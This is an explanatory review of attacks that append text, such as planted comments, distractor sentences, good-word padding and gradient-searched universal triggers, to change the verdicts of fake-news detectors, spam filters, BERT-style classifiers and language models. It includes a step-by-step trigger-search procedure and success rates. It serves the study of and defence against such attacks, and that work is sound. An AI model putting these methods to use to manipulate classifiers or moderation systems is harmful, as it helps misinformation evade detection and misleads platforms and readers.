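# Attacks that add text to a document to change a credibility classifier's verdict

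## What credibility classifiers read and who can add to it

A credibility classifier is a program that labels a news article or social-media post as credible or not. Its two labels may be real and fake news, or non-rumour and rumour, depending on its training data. Researchers usually call these programs fake news detectors, and they build them because expert fact-checking is too slow to catch a story while it spreads. Many detectors process the comments and replies under a story as well as the story itself. Anyone with an account can write these comments and replies, which makes an appended-text attack (also called a "concatenative" attack) possible. In this attack, the attacker changes the verdict by adding text to the classifier's input while leaving the original text as it was.

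*MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) gives an example using an article that *The Guardian* posted on Twitter on 4 June 2018. A detector built on a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, correctly labelled the article real. The label changed to fake when the researchers added one comment to the detector's input: "he's a conservative from a few months ago". A text generator that they had trained against a detector wrote the comment. It makes no claim about the article, it has no link or odd spelling, and a moderator would have no obvious reason to remove it. A comment like this, which someone posts or inserts to change a classifier's verdict, is a planted comment.

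### From text to verdict

A neural detector first needs an encoder to turn text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's content. A comment-aware detector, which reads user comments as well as the article, usually has two branches. In the experiments of Le and colleagues, one branch started from a vector of 512 numbers for the article's body, or for its title where the dataset had no body. The other branch turned the first ten comments into a second vector. Most of their detectors then joined the two vectors end to end and passed the result to a final layer, which gave one probability for "real" and one for "fake".

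Designs differ mostly in how they handle the comments. One detector in that study encoded each comment separately and averaged the results, while another processed the comments in order, so a comment's position mattered. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2026) encoded the article and every comment with the same pretrained language model, BERT, and then joined the outputs. The simplest design has no branches. For its rumour-detection task, *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) turned each Twitter thread into one long text, the opening post followed by the replies, and gave that to the classifier. In all of these designs, a new comment changes the numbers that reach the final layer if the detector reads it.

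### The detectors that recur

Four classifier designs recur in the attack experiments. One of them, TextCNN, slides small filters over a text, a few words at a time, and builds a vector from their outputs. Some researchers run TextCNN on the article alone, so comments cannot affect its verdict, but the version that Le and colleagues attacked applies the filters to the average of the comment vectors and joins the output to the article's vector.

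*CSI* (Ruchansky, Seo and Liu, 2017) describes a detector with three modules, Capture, Score and Integrate. Capture is a recurrent network that processes the number, spacing, authors and text of the posts about an article over time. Score rates each user by how much their activity resembles that of a group promoting fake stories, and Integrate combines the two outputs into a label for the article. The version in Le and colleagues' experiments uses neither the article's text nor user data, which their datasets lacked. It classifies a story only by the wording of its comments and lacks Score, the one module that might have detected a suspicious account.

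The third design is dEFEND. Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *dEFEND*, wanted a detector that would also show which sentences and comments its verdict rests on. It encodes the article sentence by sentence and the comments one by one, and then compares every comment with every sentence. If the sentence vectors are the columns of a matrix S and the comment vectors the columns of a matrix C, the comparison is

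F = tanh(CᵀWS),

where W holds weights that the network learns in training. The entry of F in row j and column i measures how closely comment j bears on sentence i. From F, S and C the network computes an attention weight for each sentence and each comment, with each set of weights summing to 1. It forms a weighted sum of the sentence vectors and another of the comment vectors, puts the two side by side, and passes them to the final layer. This two-way weighting is what "co-attention" refers to.

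The weights are meant to favour informative comments. Under a false story about Mike Pence, a comment asking where Pence said such a thing should count for more than one saying he is right. But the weights differ less than this suggests in one published case, a story claiming that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. A comment explaining that a president has no power to do this received a weight of 0.0160, twice the 0.0080 given to a stray, unrelated fragment.

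RoBERTa is a general-purpose language model, pretrained on a large body of text, that researchers fine-tune by training it further on labelled examples. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) added a single classification layer to models of this kind and trained all the parameters. They found that the resulting classifiers could match or beat much more elaborate detectors. Koren, Underwood and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, dEFEND and TextCNN in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*. Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) chose the same three targets in *A New Attack Surface*, so researchers have tested even recent comment attacks on classifiers whose designs are several years old.

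### Why designers use comments

A writer of fake news can imitate the style of real news, and a classifier given only the article has no outside facts to check it against. Readers sometimes have those facts and respond by objecting, expressing doubt or pointing out an impossibility. A classifier can detect these reactions without any information about the subject.

Shu and colleagues measured the gain from reading comments as well as articles on two collections of fact-checked news, PolitiFact and GossipCop. dEFEND reached an accuracy of 90.4% on PolitiFact and 80.8% on GossipCop, against 83.7% and 74.2% for the best model that read only the article. A model that read only the comments scored 84.6% and 75.3%, slightly better than the best article-only model on both collections, so the comments were about as useful for classification as the articles.

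The gain of almost seven points is probably real but less exact than it looks. The best article-only model had a different architecture from dEFEND, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the comments. The PolitiFact collection also held only 415 articles. A quarter of them formed the test set, so seven points amount to about seven articles, although the researchers averaged over five random splits. An improvement of this size is still reason enough for a designer to want comments in the input, and the obvious remedy of ignoring them would give up that gain.

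### The datasets

Most of the experiments draw on six datasets. The sizes below are for the versions used by Shu and colleagues (PolitiFact), Le and colleagues (GossipCop and PHEME) and Tong and colleagues (the other three). Other studies filter the same datasets differently, so their sizes differ.

| Dataset | Contents | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | News checked by the political fact-checking site of that name, with related tweets | Real, fake | 415 articles |
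| GossipCop | Mostly celebrity news checked by the site of that name, with related tweets | Real, fake | 4,792 articles |
| PHEME | Twitter threads about nine breaking news events | Rumour, non-rumour | About 5,500 threads |
| Weibo16 | Posts and comments from the Chinese platform Weibo | Real, fake | 1,697 posts |
| Weibo20 | A later collection from Weibo | Real, fake | 2,724 posts |
| RumourEval-19 | English-language rumours, with a stance label on each reply | Real, fake | 543 posts |

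The labels differ in meaning. The attack papers count PHEME's rumours as "fake" and its non-rumours as "real", but a rumour in PHEME is a story that was unconfirmed when it circulated, and some rumours turn out to be true.

Accuracy on these collections can also overstate how good a detector is. Pelrine and colleagues showed that on another Twitter dataset, Twitter16, a classifier could match the best published results using only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which reveal its date. They found a milder form of the same leak in FakeNewsNet, the source of both PolitiFact and GossipCop.

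Some of the targeted classifiers were inaccurate even before any attack. In Le and colleagues' experiments, dEFEND was the most accurate, at 76% on GossipCop and 78% on PHEME. The reduced version of CSI scored 65% and 61%. Answering "real" every time would score about 60% on GossipCop and 64% on PHEME, if the test articles have the same mix as the full datasets. Fooling a detector that is no more accurate than a constant answer is very little evidence about detectors in general.

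### Who can change the input, and to what end

The publisher of an article controls its headline and body, and can reword them or add text. An outsider can't change the article but can open an account and comment on it. Le and colleagues designed their attack for outsiders because earlier attacks mostly assumed that the attacker owned the article. Commenting has some advantages for an attacker. Comments stay open after publication, and people expect slang, abbreviations and loose grammar in them, so clumsy wording is less noticeable than in a news story. Penn State's account of the work, *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments*, also stresses that the attacker need not be the story's author.

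An attacker may attempt promotion, which makes fake news pass as real so that a platform leaves it up or omits a warning, or demotion, which gets real news labelled fake. A publisher has good reason to promote its own false stories but little reason to demote its true ones, so demotion is mainly an outsider's attack on someone else's reporting, as in the *Guardian* example.

Studies differ in which direction of label change they count. Koren and colleagues tried both directions. Tong and colleagues count any change from a correct to an incorrect label as a success. The targeted attacks of Przybyła and colleagues cover only promotion, which makes a non-credible text pass as credible, and they use only non-credible texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

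### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and can compute its gradients. Gradients show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the verdict, so the attacker can use them to find a comment that changes the verdict instead of guessing. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and can at most query the classifier.

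An attacker with query access submits a text, looks at the label that comes back (sometimes with a score), and tries another version. In one of Przybyła and colleagues' tests of word substitution, an attack program tried 26 rewordings of a sentence before it found one that reversed a propaganda classifier's verdict. The classifier had been almost 95% certain of its verdict on the original. Each attempt requires a query, and a service can limit queries or notice a burst of them.

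An attacker who cannot query the target classifier can train a surrogate, or stand-in classifier, and attack that with full white-box knowledge. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that text written to fool the surrogate also fools the target. Le and colleagues did this without any queries, which made the attack harder, but they assumed that the surrogate and the target had learned from the same dataset, which made it easier. They argue that reliably labelled fake news is scarce and mostly public, so two developers will end up with much the same examples, though they concede that the overlap would be partial in practice. Koren and colleagues also used surrogates to avoid querying the target, and likewise gave the attacker the datasets.

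Przybyła and colleagues doubt that an attacker on a real platform would know either everything about the classifier or nothing. Companies rarely publish their classifiers and probably update them often, which rules out most white-box attacks. But a few architectures dominate the field, so an attacker can make a fair guess at which one a platform uses. The researchers' benchmark therefore gives the attacker the classifier's scores, its training data and a general description of its architecture. It sets no limit on queries but records how many each attack needs. This setup is still generous to the attacker, since a platform need not reveal scores.

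### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of articles classified correctly before the attack that the classifier gets wrong after it. Articles it already got wrong are excluded.

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 articles and gets 760 right, which matches dEFEND's accuracy on GossipCop in Le and colleagues' experiments. If an attacker adds one comment to each article and 600 of the 760 correct verdicts flip, the attack success rate is 600/760, or 79%.

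Now suppose that an ordinary comment, written with no intention to deceive, would already have flipped 380 of them. The baseline is then 50%, and the attacker's skill accounts for at most the remaining 29 percentage points. With a baseline of 5%, a rate of 79% would mean a powerful attack on a fairly steady detector, but with a baseline of 50%, it mostly means that the detector is unsteady and almost anything will change its verdict. These problems need different fixes, and whoever runs the detector can't distinguish them from the 79% rate alone.

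Le and colleagues included among their baselines a simple attack called CopyCat, which reuses an existing comment from a related article that carries the label the attacker wants. On GossipCop, it had a success rate of 80.2% against dEFEND and 77.4% against TextCNN. More sophisticated methods tested on that dataset should be compared with these rates rather than with zero. CopyCat is not quite a neutral baseline, because choosing a comment by label already favours the attacker. The same results include a row marked only "baseline", with lower rates of 50% to 65% across the five black-box detectors on GossipCop.

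All these figures come from articles with no other comments, which Le and colleagues call the most optimistic situation for the attacker. The planted comment was therefore the only one the detector received, which may partly explain the high baseline.

Similar caution applies to the results of Tong and colleagues. Across their datasets, the average attack success rate rises from 14.5% with no malicious comments to 28.7% with three. The first figure is about half the second, yet by their own formula it should be zero, since nothing has changed that could flip a verdict. Something other than the planted comments must therefore account for it.

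## Why added text can change the verdict on an unchanged article

A changed verdict is an error only if the added text leaves the correct verdict unchanged. Jia and Liang (2017) set this condition for concatenative attacks in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They attacked programs that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. The attack added one sentence to the end of the paragraph, and the sentence was valid if a person who read it would still give the original answer.

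A program was given a paragraph in which John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and was asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. It correctly answered "John Elway", but switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence about Jeff Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The added sentence is about a different game and doesn't mention anyone's age, but its wording resembles the question.

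### The reading-comprehension experiment

A program built such sentences by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, supplying a false answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attack then tried up to five of the remaining sentences on the target and kept the one that produced the worst answer. Across sixteen published programs, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between a program's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

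The attacker needs little access to the program. On the four programs that the researchers studied most closely, adding a random approved sentence, chosen without any queries, cut the average score from 75.7% to about 43%. The most damaging sentence cut it to 31.3%. When the added text did not have to be grammatical, ten words picked by trial and error, over many queries, cut it to 6.7%.

People still mostly answered correctly when they saw a random added sentence, though their score fell from 92.6% to 89.2%. The researchers read 100 of one program's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question.

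Retraining one program on attacked examples raised its score under attack from 34.8% to 70.4%, but most of this gain disappeared when the attack changed. When the researchers moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained program scored 39.2%, against 34.3% for the original. The retrained program had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

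Newer models share the weakness of the 2017 programs. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems without changing the verified answers. The average accuracy of 38 language models fell 12.3 percentage points from 58.7% on the clean problems, and 37 of the 38 did worse. Models that reason before answering lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

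Added text still does more harm when it resembles the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on eleven datasets. Its average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when they added a random document, and to 48.0 when they added a passage that another model had written to suit the question.

Jia and Liang contrast their result with a better-known failure in image recognition, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to see can change the label. Such an image classifier is oversensitive because it reacts to a meaningless change. The reading programs were overly stable because they still treated a sentence as an answer to the question after a changed name or date had altered its meaning.

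A comment-aware detector can be oversensitive and overstable at once. The detector in the *Guardian* example was oversensitive, because an irrelevant remark changed its label. But the cause may have been overstability, if the remark shared enough wording with comments under fake stories that the detector treated it as one of them. The difference matters for repairs, because training a model to ignore small changes in wording reduces oversensitivity but could make overstability worse.

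### When a comment is real evidence

The validity condition is easy to check in reading comprehension because the paragraph contains the answer. The truth of a news story, however, depends on facts outside the text. A comment cannot change those facts, so every planted comment literally meets the condition. But a detector has to estimate the label from its input, and some comments should change that estimate.

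Suppose a commenter on a true story falsely claims that the ministry it quotes has just denied it. A careful reader who couldn't check the claim would also become less confident in the story. If the detector now labels the story fake, the label is wrong, but doubt is a reasonable response to a denial, and the error comes from trusting an unknown account. The planted comment in the *Guardian* example gives no reason to doubt the story, so that error comes from how the detector processes language. If a commenter correctly points out something impossible in a fake story that the detector had labelled real, the change of verdict is a correction.

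An attack success rate leaves out such corrections, but it counts both the invented denial and the meaningless remark as successes. Showing people the same article with and without the comment, as Jia and Liang did with their paragraphs, would help distinguish them.

Probability theory gives a more exact account. A comment c is evidence that a story is fake to the extent that people write it more often under fake stories than under real ones, which is the ratio

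P(c | fake) / P(c | real).

A detector learns such ratios from threads in which most people were reacting to the story. An attacker instead chooses comments for their effect on the detector. Someone promoting false stories will put reassuring comments under those stories, so the true ratio for planted comments can be the reverse of the one the detector learned. Words that are good evidence when a sincere reader writes them are then misleading when an attacker does, and the detector may be unable to tell from the text alone who wrote them.

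### When every word adds to the score

How far a planted comment moves the verdict depends on how the classifier combines its evidence. The simplest method is addition. A naive Bayes classifier treats the words of a text as independent of one another within each class, which gives

log [P(fake | text) / P(real | text)] = log [P(fake) / P(real)] + Σ log [P(word | fake) / P(word | real)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the text is fake. The classifier labels the text "fake" if this value is positive and "real" if it is negative. Each word adds its own fixed weight to the value.

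For example, a classifier might give an article log-odds of +3.0, which corresponds to a 95% probability of being fake. If an attacker adds seven words with a weight of −0.5 each, the score falls to −0.5, below the threshold of zero, and the classifier labels the article real. The added words need only a weak association with real news, since a weight of −0.5 means a word is only about 1.65 times as common in real news as in fake news.

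The article's own words still contribute +3.0 after the attack, but the planted words outweigh them. Only the size of the original score protects the article, so a longer article is safer only if its extra text adds evidence. The attacker needs seven different words if the classifier records only whether each word occurs, but can repeat one word seven times if it counts occurrences.

### The precedent of spam filters

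Spammers used this method before anyone tried it on credibility classifiers. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words typical of legitimate email a spammer would have to add to get a message delivered. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter learns them by logistic regression. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

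| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English and rare in spam, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found by querying the filter | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Best words found by querying the filter | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

The figures for attacks without queries come from the most effective of four word sources, but the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. An attacker who could not test the result might therefore need about twice as many words, or more.

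Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been padding their messages with them. A filter's weights so reflect what earlier attackers added to the training data. Planted comments in the training data would affect a credibility classifier in the same way.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to defeat by querying. It missed 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms, but it relied on larger weights. Adding the single most effective word moved a typical spam message 63% of the way past the maximum entropy filter, against 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) reports that, on another spam collection, the attacker similarly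 had to change more words when classifiers had more even weights.

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, their query-based attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to more than 99%. After they added attacked messages to the training data, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the new attacks in this test used the same word lists as the training examples. Jia and Liang's retrained program also did well until they changed the attack, so Lowd and Meek's result mainly supports retraining faster than the attacker can find new words.

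A single added sentence can mislead a neural spam filter, even though such filters do not simply add up word weights. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, added a sentence with a high spam score to legitimate emails. The accuracy of one filter, a transformer (the same type of network as BERT), fell from 97.2% to 56.0%. About half of the test messages were legitimate, so the filter misclassified most of the legitimate ones. Adding a legitimate sentence to spam lowered accuracy only to 96.3%. For this filter, making legitimate email look like spam (the counterpart of demotion) was much easier than making spam look legitimate (the counterpart of promotion).

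### How many words are enough

These experiments show that suitable words existed for particular filters. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues argue that such words should exist for almost any classifier with a large vocabulary and limited training data. Most words have nothing to do with the label, but some will by chance occur more often in one class of the training data. The classifier learns these chance associations along with the real signals.

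Their Proposition 2 turns this into a bound. Suppose that V uninformative words are equally common in both classes, each with a probability of at most p. An article has L words, of which at most a fraction r are informative, and each informative word contributes at most η to the correct label. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the number of inserted words needed to change the label is at most

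⌈ rLη / (σ(p) · Φ⁻¹(ρ^(1/V))) ⌉, where σ(p)² = (1/D)(1/p − 1).

Here D is the size of the training set, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the outer brackets mean rounding up.

The numerator is the most evidence the article can contain, which is rL informative words worth η each. The denominator is the largest weight that an uninformative word receives by chance. Such a word should have a weight of zero, but its estimated weight varies around zero with a standard deviation of at least σ(p), and the spread is wider when the word is rare or the dataset is small. The attacker can choose the largest of V such weights, which exceeds σ(p) · Φ⁻¹(ρ^(1/V)) with probability 1 − ρ. Dividing the article's evidence by this weight gives the number of insertions.

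In an invented but plausible example, the training set contains a million words, and 10,000 uninformative words each make up at most one ten-thousandth of the text. Then σ(p) is about 0.1. For a 95% guarantee, the normal term is about 3.43, so the best accidental word is worth at least 0.34. An article with ten informative words worth 0.3 each has a total of 3.0, as in the additive example above, and nine insertions are enough to offset it. With ten times as much training data, the attacker would need 28.

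The proof covers only naive Bayes with equally common classes, and it assumes that all the inserted words are about as strong as the strongest one. That is nearly true in the example, where Proposition 1 of the same paper gives an expected 13 or so words with weights above 0.3, and ten of those are enough. The assumption is unnecessary if the classifier counts repetitions, because the attacker can repeat the strongest word. The paper's main text and its proof also define two symbols differently. D stands for documents in one and words in the other, and η changes from a ratio of probabilities to the logarithm of that ratio. The numbers above use the proof's definitions.

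For neural networks, the central step is to assume that adding an accidental word raises the score of the attacker's preferred label by at least a fixed amount. This assumption can fail, because the effect of a word may depend on the words around it. The paper's experiments do not test the assumption, because they replace words with near-synonyms instead of adding any. They do show that the classifiers depend on individual words. Replacing roughly a tenth of the words cut one recurrent network's accuracy on fake news from 93.1% to 30.0%.

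Proposition 2 is therefore best read as an explanation of why short additions can work, not as a reliable estimate of how much text must be added to change a modern detector's verdict. It also does not specify which words to add. Finding them requires a search, such as the gradient-based search for universal triggers.

### When the classifier averages comments

Many comment-aware detectors average the comments, which gives each one a share of a fixed total. Suppose that a detector computes

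log-odds of fake = 1 + 2 × (mean comment score),

where the 1 comes from the article. Four genuine comments at +0.5 each give a mean of 0.5 and log-odds of 2.0, so the verdict is "fake". If the attacker adds one comment at −3, the mean falls to −0.2 and the log-odds to 0.6, and the verdict stands. A second such comment brings the mean to −0.67 and the log-odds to −0.33, and the article now passes as real.

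When the classifier averages comment scores instead of adding them, genuine comments dilute planted ones. In this example, the attacker needs more than two planted comments for every five genuine ones, or 41 in a thread with 100 genuine comments. If nobody else has commented, there is no dilution, and a single planted comment lowers the log-odds from the article's own 1 to −5, a probability of less than 1% that the story is fake.

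Le and colleagues tested this situation, which is realistic in the first minutes after publication. Averaging lets one extreme value cancel several moderate ones. Using a median instead would reduce this weakness.

### When the classifier uses attention

Attention replaces the equal shares with learned ones. The network gives each comment a relevance score s and usually converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

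weight of comment i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Because the softmax function is exponential, a moderate lead in relevance score becomes a large lead in weight. If four genuine comments have equal scores and a planted comment scores 3 points higher, the planted comment gets a weight of e³ / (e³ + 4), or about 83%, and each genuine comment gets about 4%.

With the comment scores from the averaging example, the weighted mean is now −2.42 and the log-odds are −3.84. One planted comment among four genuine ones now reverses the verdict, which it did not do under the plain average. More genuine comments reduce its influence only slowly; with 40 of them, the planted comment would still have a third of the total weight.

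The mechanism that favours informative comments also favours a planted comment with a high relevance score. Because dEFEND compares each comment with the article's sentences, repeating the article's terms might raise that score. Jia and Liang likewise put words from the question into their added sentences to attract the model's attention. These words helped, but an attack that used only common English words still cut the average score of the four programs to 46.1%.

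A lead of 3 points may overstate the attacker's advantage. In the published dEFEND example about Iranian citizenship, the informative comment had only twice the weight of the stray fragment, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.7. At that lead, a planted comment among four genuine ones would get a third of the weight instead of 83%. Lee and colleagues found that language models put disproportionate attention on distracting text, particularly when they answered wrongly. That fits the mechanism but does not prove that attention caused the errors.

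### When the input has a length limit

Added text has no effect if the classifier never receives it. Most classifiers have a maximum input length, which is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for BERT and RoBERTa. If a post and its replies form one long text, as in Przybyła and colleagues' rumour task, a late reply may fall outside the limit.

The best measurements of how the position of added material matters come from malware detectors. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) examined 200 malware files and found that 13% already exceeded the two-megabyte limit of the detector MalConv, so nothing added at the end of those files could change its verdict. Within the limit, *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) found that the first bytes of a file influenced MalConv's score much more on average than later ones, partly because files differ in length and later positions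 are often empty. News articles also differ in length, so a similar effect is plausible in credibility classifiers, though its size could be quite different.

A limit on how many comments a detector reads can also help an attacker who posts early. If the detector reads only the first ten, as Le and colleagues' detectors did, three planted comments among them are enough to change the verdict under the averaging formula above, even if hundreds of genuine comments follow. Without the limit, the attacker would have to keep adding comments as genuine ones arrived.

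### The price of ignoring comments

A classifier that ignores comments cannot be attacked through them, but it loses the information that genuine readers provide. Giving comments less weight loses some of that information too. If the averaging detector multiplied the mean comment score by 1 instead of 2, the two planted comments would leave the log-odds at +0.33, and the attack would fail. But suppose a fake story is written so well that the article alone contributes −0.8, and it has four genuine comments at +0.5. With a multiplier of 2, the log-odds would be +0.2 and the detector would catch the story. With a multiplier of 1, they would be −0.3 and the detector would miss it.

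Some spam filters limit the effect of added words instead of ignoring them. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a filter with no negative weights, in which a word can raise the spam score but never lower it, so adding innocent words doesn't help spam get through. In a credibility classifier, the same rule would stop added text from lowering an article's fake score (promotion), but an outsider could still add words that raise it (demotion). Comments that correctly vouch for a true story would also be unable to lower its fake score.

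*Adversarial classification* (2018) describes a less drastic approach, a spam filter that estimates how likely it is that an attacker inserted some of the words and takes into account what the message may have looked like before. A credibility classifier that reads comments needs something similar, because a comment's value depends on who might have written it and why. However, the estimate depends on assumptions about the attacker's aims, and the worked example allows for only one inserted word.

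Whether comments are worth using depends partly on how common attacks are. On GossipCop, dEFEND was 6.6 points more accurate than the best article-only model, but the CopyCat attack reversed about four in five correct verdicts from Le and colleagues' version of dEFEND. If both results held for a single detector, its accuracy would be about 65 points lower on attacked articles, and using comments would improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about one article in ten were attacked. This estimate is rough because CopyCat was tested without genuine comments present. Attackers also choose their targets, so even if they attacked far fewer articles, they could pick those where a wrong label does the most harm.

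## Experiments with fixed phrases and padding in the article text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, described a search that uses a classifier's gradients to find the added words that move its verdict most. They wanted a universal trigger, a fixed phrase that changes a classifier's output on many different inputs. Only the search requires white-box access, so one skilled attacker can share a trigger with any number of unskilled ones. Their example of a real attack is adding a sentence to a fake news article to make it pass as legitimate, but they tested triggers on other language tasks, not on a credibility classifier.

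### How the search finds a trigger

The attacker chooses a target label ỹ and looks for the trigger t that minimises

average over texts x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)).

Here f(t; x) is the classifier's output for text x with the trigger attached, and the loss L is small when the classifier confidently gives the label ỹ. Trying every possible phrase would take far too long, so the search improves one phrase a word at a time:

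1. The attacker picks a length, starts from a neutral phrase such as "the the the", and attaches it to every text in a batch, for example a batch of positive film reviews.
2. The classifier processes the batch. The attacker then computes the average gradient g of the loss for each trigger word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the classifier.
3. For each position, the attacker estimates how the loss would change if another word took the place of the current one. With e as the current word's embedding and e′ as the candidate's, the estimate is (e′ − e) · g.
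4. The attacker takes the candidates with the lowest estimates (20, say), measures their actual loss on the batch, and keeps the best few.
5. The attacker repeats the process on new batches until the phrase stops improving.

In an invented example where each embedding has two numbers, let e = (0, 0) and g = (0.2, −0.5). The estimate is −0.3 for a candidate at (1, 1) and −1.2 for one at (−1, 2), so the second should lower the loss more. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line near the current word, which is why step 4 checks the candidates on real texts.

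Step 3 adapts a method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) for changing characters and words inside a text. The method ranks every possible swap using one run of the classifier and one gradient computation, whereas testing the swaps directly would need a run for each. *HotFlip* mainly targeted a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them by topic. The attack misled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories even when the wrong label had to reach 90% confidence. When 50% confidence was enough, the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average.

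Swapping whole words was much harder, because a swapped word can change the meaning of the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements that were close in meaning and had the same part of speech, and they left function words unchanged. On film reviews, the attack succeeded for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The trigger search leaves the original words in place, so it can use almost the whole vocabulary.

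### What triggers did to other classifiers

On the same film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion from their triggers, since adding "awful" to a review would prove little. A nonsensical three-word trigger still cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, and on positive reviews it was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

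A second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When the second sentence did follow from the first, adding a single word made one model label 99.43% of the pairs as contradictions. Accuracy on pairs that really were contradictory fell by only 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. The researchers suspect that these models accept a sentence as following when it shares many words with the first one, and a fixed trigger can't share words with every pair.

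The effective trigger words were mostly those most strongly associated with the target label in the training data. When the researchers skipped the gradient search and took such words directly from the data, one model's accuracy fell below 4% on pairs in which one sentence did follow from the other. An attacker who has the training data may therefore not need access to the classifier, much like the spammers who padded their messages with words typical of legitimate email.

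How well the triggers worked on other models varied by task. A sentence-pair model not used to build them lost 90 points on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, slightly more than the two models that were used. In question answering, one trigger made the original model give the attacker's chosen answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, but only 4.2% to 21.9% on three other models. The researchers built these question-answering triggers for the start of a paragraph, but many still worked at the end, where a comment would normally come. The trigger for "why" questions worked better there, with its success rate rising from 31.6% to 37.4%.

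### A new sentence for each text

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, gave up universality and generated a separate sentence for each text. Their attack starts from an ordinary sentence, which may come from the text itself. An encoder follows the sentence's grammatical structure and turns it into a vector z, and a decoder can turn such vectors back into sentences. The attacker then uses gradients to find a shift z* that minimises

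‖z*‖ + c · f(z + z*),

where f measures how far the classifier is from the target label once the decoded sentence is in its input, and c sets the balance between a small shift and a successful attack. One version shifts a vector for every word. The other shifts a single vector for the whole sentence and produces more fluent text.

Wang and colleagues attacked BERT and a smaller attention-based network, both trained to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews. Each network was right about 70% of the time. The attack added a new sentence to the start of the review and counted as a success only if the predicted rating went to the opposite extreme, for example five stars for a bad review. With white-box access, the word-level version succeeded on 99.0% of reviews against BERT and 95.6% against the other network. Sentences built to attack one network succeeded against the other about half the time.

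Attacks transferred better when the surrogate model had the same architecture as the target. Sentences built against one copy of BERT succeeded 82.0% of the time on another copy with different parameters. Success fell to 73.9% when the sentence was moved to the end of the review and to 67.8% when it was moved to the middle. The advantage over using the smaller network as a surrogate was about 30 percentage points, so correctly guessing a platform's architecture would help an attacker considerably.

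Wang and colleagues write that the added sentences barely affected human readers, but people's accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 82%. Some of those errors may be reasonable, because readers take the added sentence for the reviewer's own, and a favourable remark is evidence of a better rating. The more fluent version was less effective, leaving BERT with an accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 0.7% for the less fluent one.

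The same experiments suggest that universal triggers are much less effective against pretrained models. When BERT answered questions about a paragraph, a universal trigger produced the attacker's exact answer in 1.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a sentence written for the specific input. On an older model, the figures were 21.2% and 71.2%. The researchers were promoting a rival method and may have put less effort into the universal triggers, but the gap on BERT is very large.

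### Padding an article with credible text

A publisher can add text from an existing article instead of generating new text. In *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) tested this by merging articles by hand and running them through Fakebox, a detector that scores how closely an article's writing resembles real news. Two unrelated articles, one about Walmart and one about local politics in Cleveland, scored 0.72 and 0.77 separately and 0.86 when merged. Merging a credible article with one that Fakebox rated as biased produced a score between those of the two originals.

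A classifier that adds up evidence would produce both results. Treating the scores as probabilities and adding the log-odds of the first two articles gives a combined score of 0.89, close to the 0.86 that Fakebox returned for the merged article. An averaging classifier would have returned a score between 0.72 and 0.77. But two examples can't establish how Fakebox works, and it was a weak target, correct on only 62% of the articles for which it gave a definite verdict.

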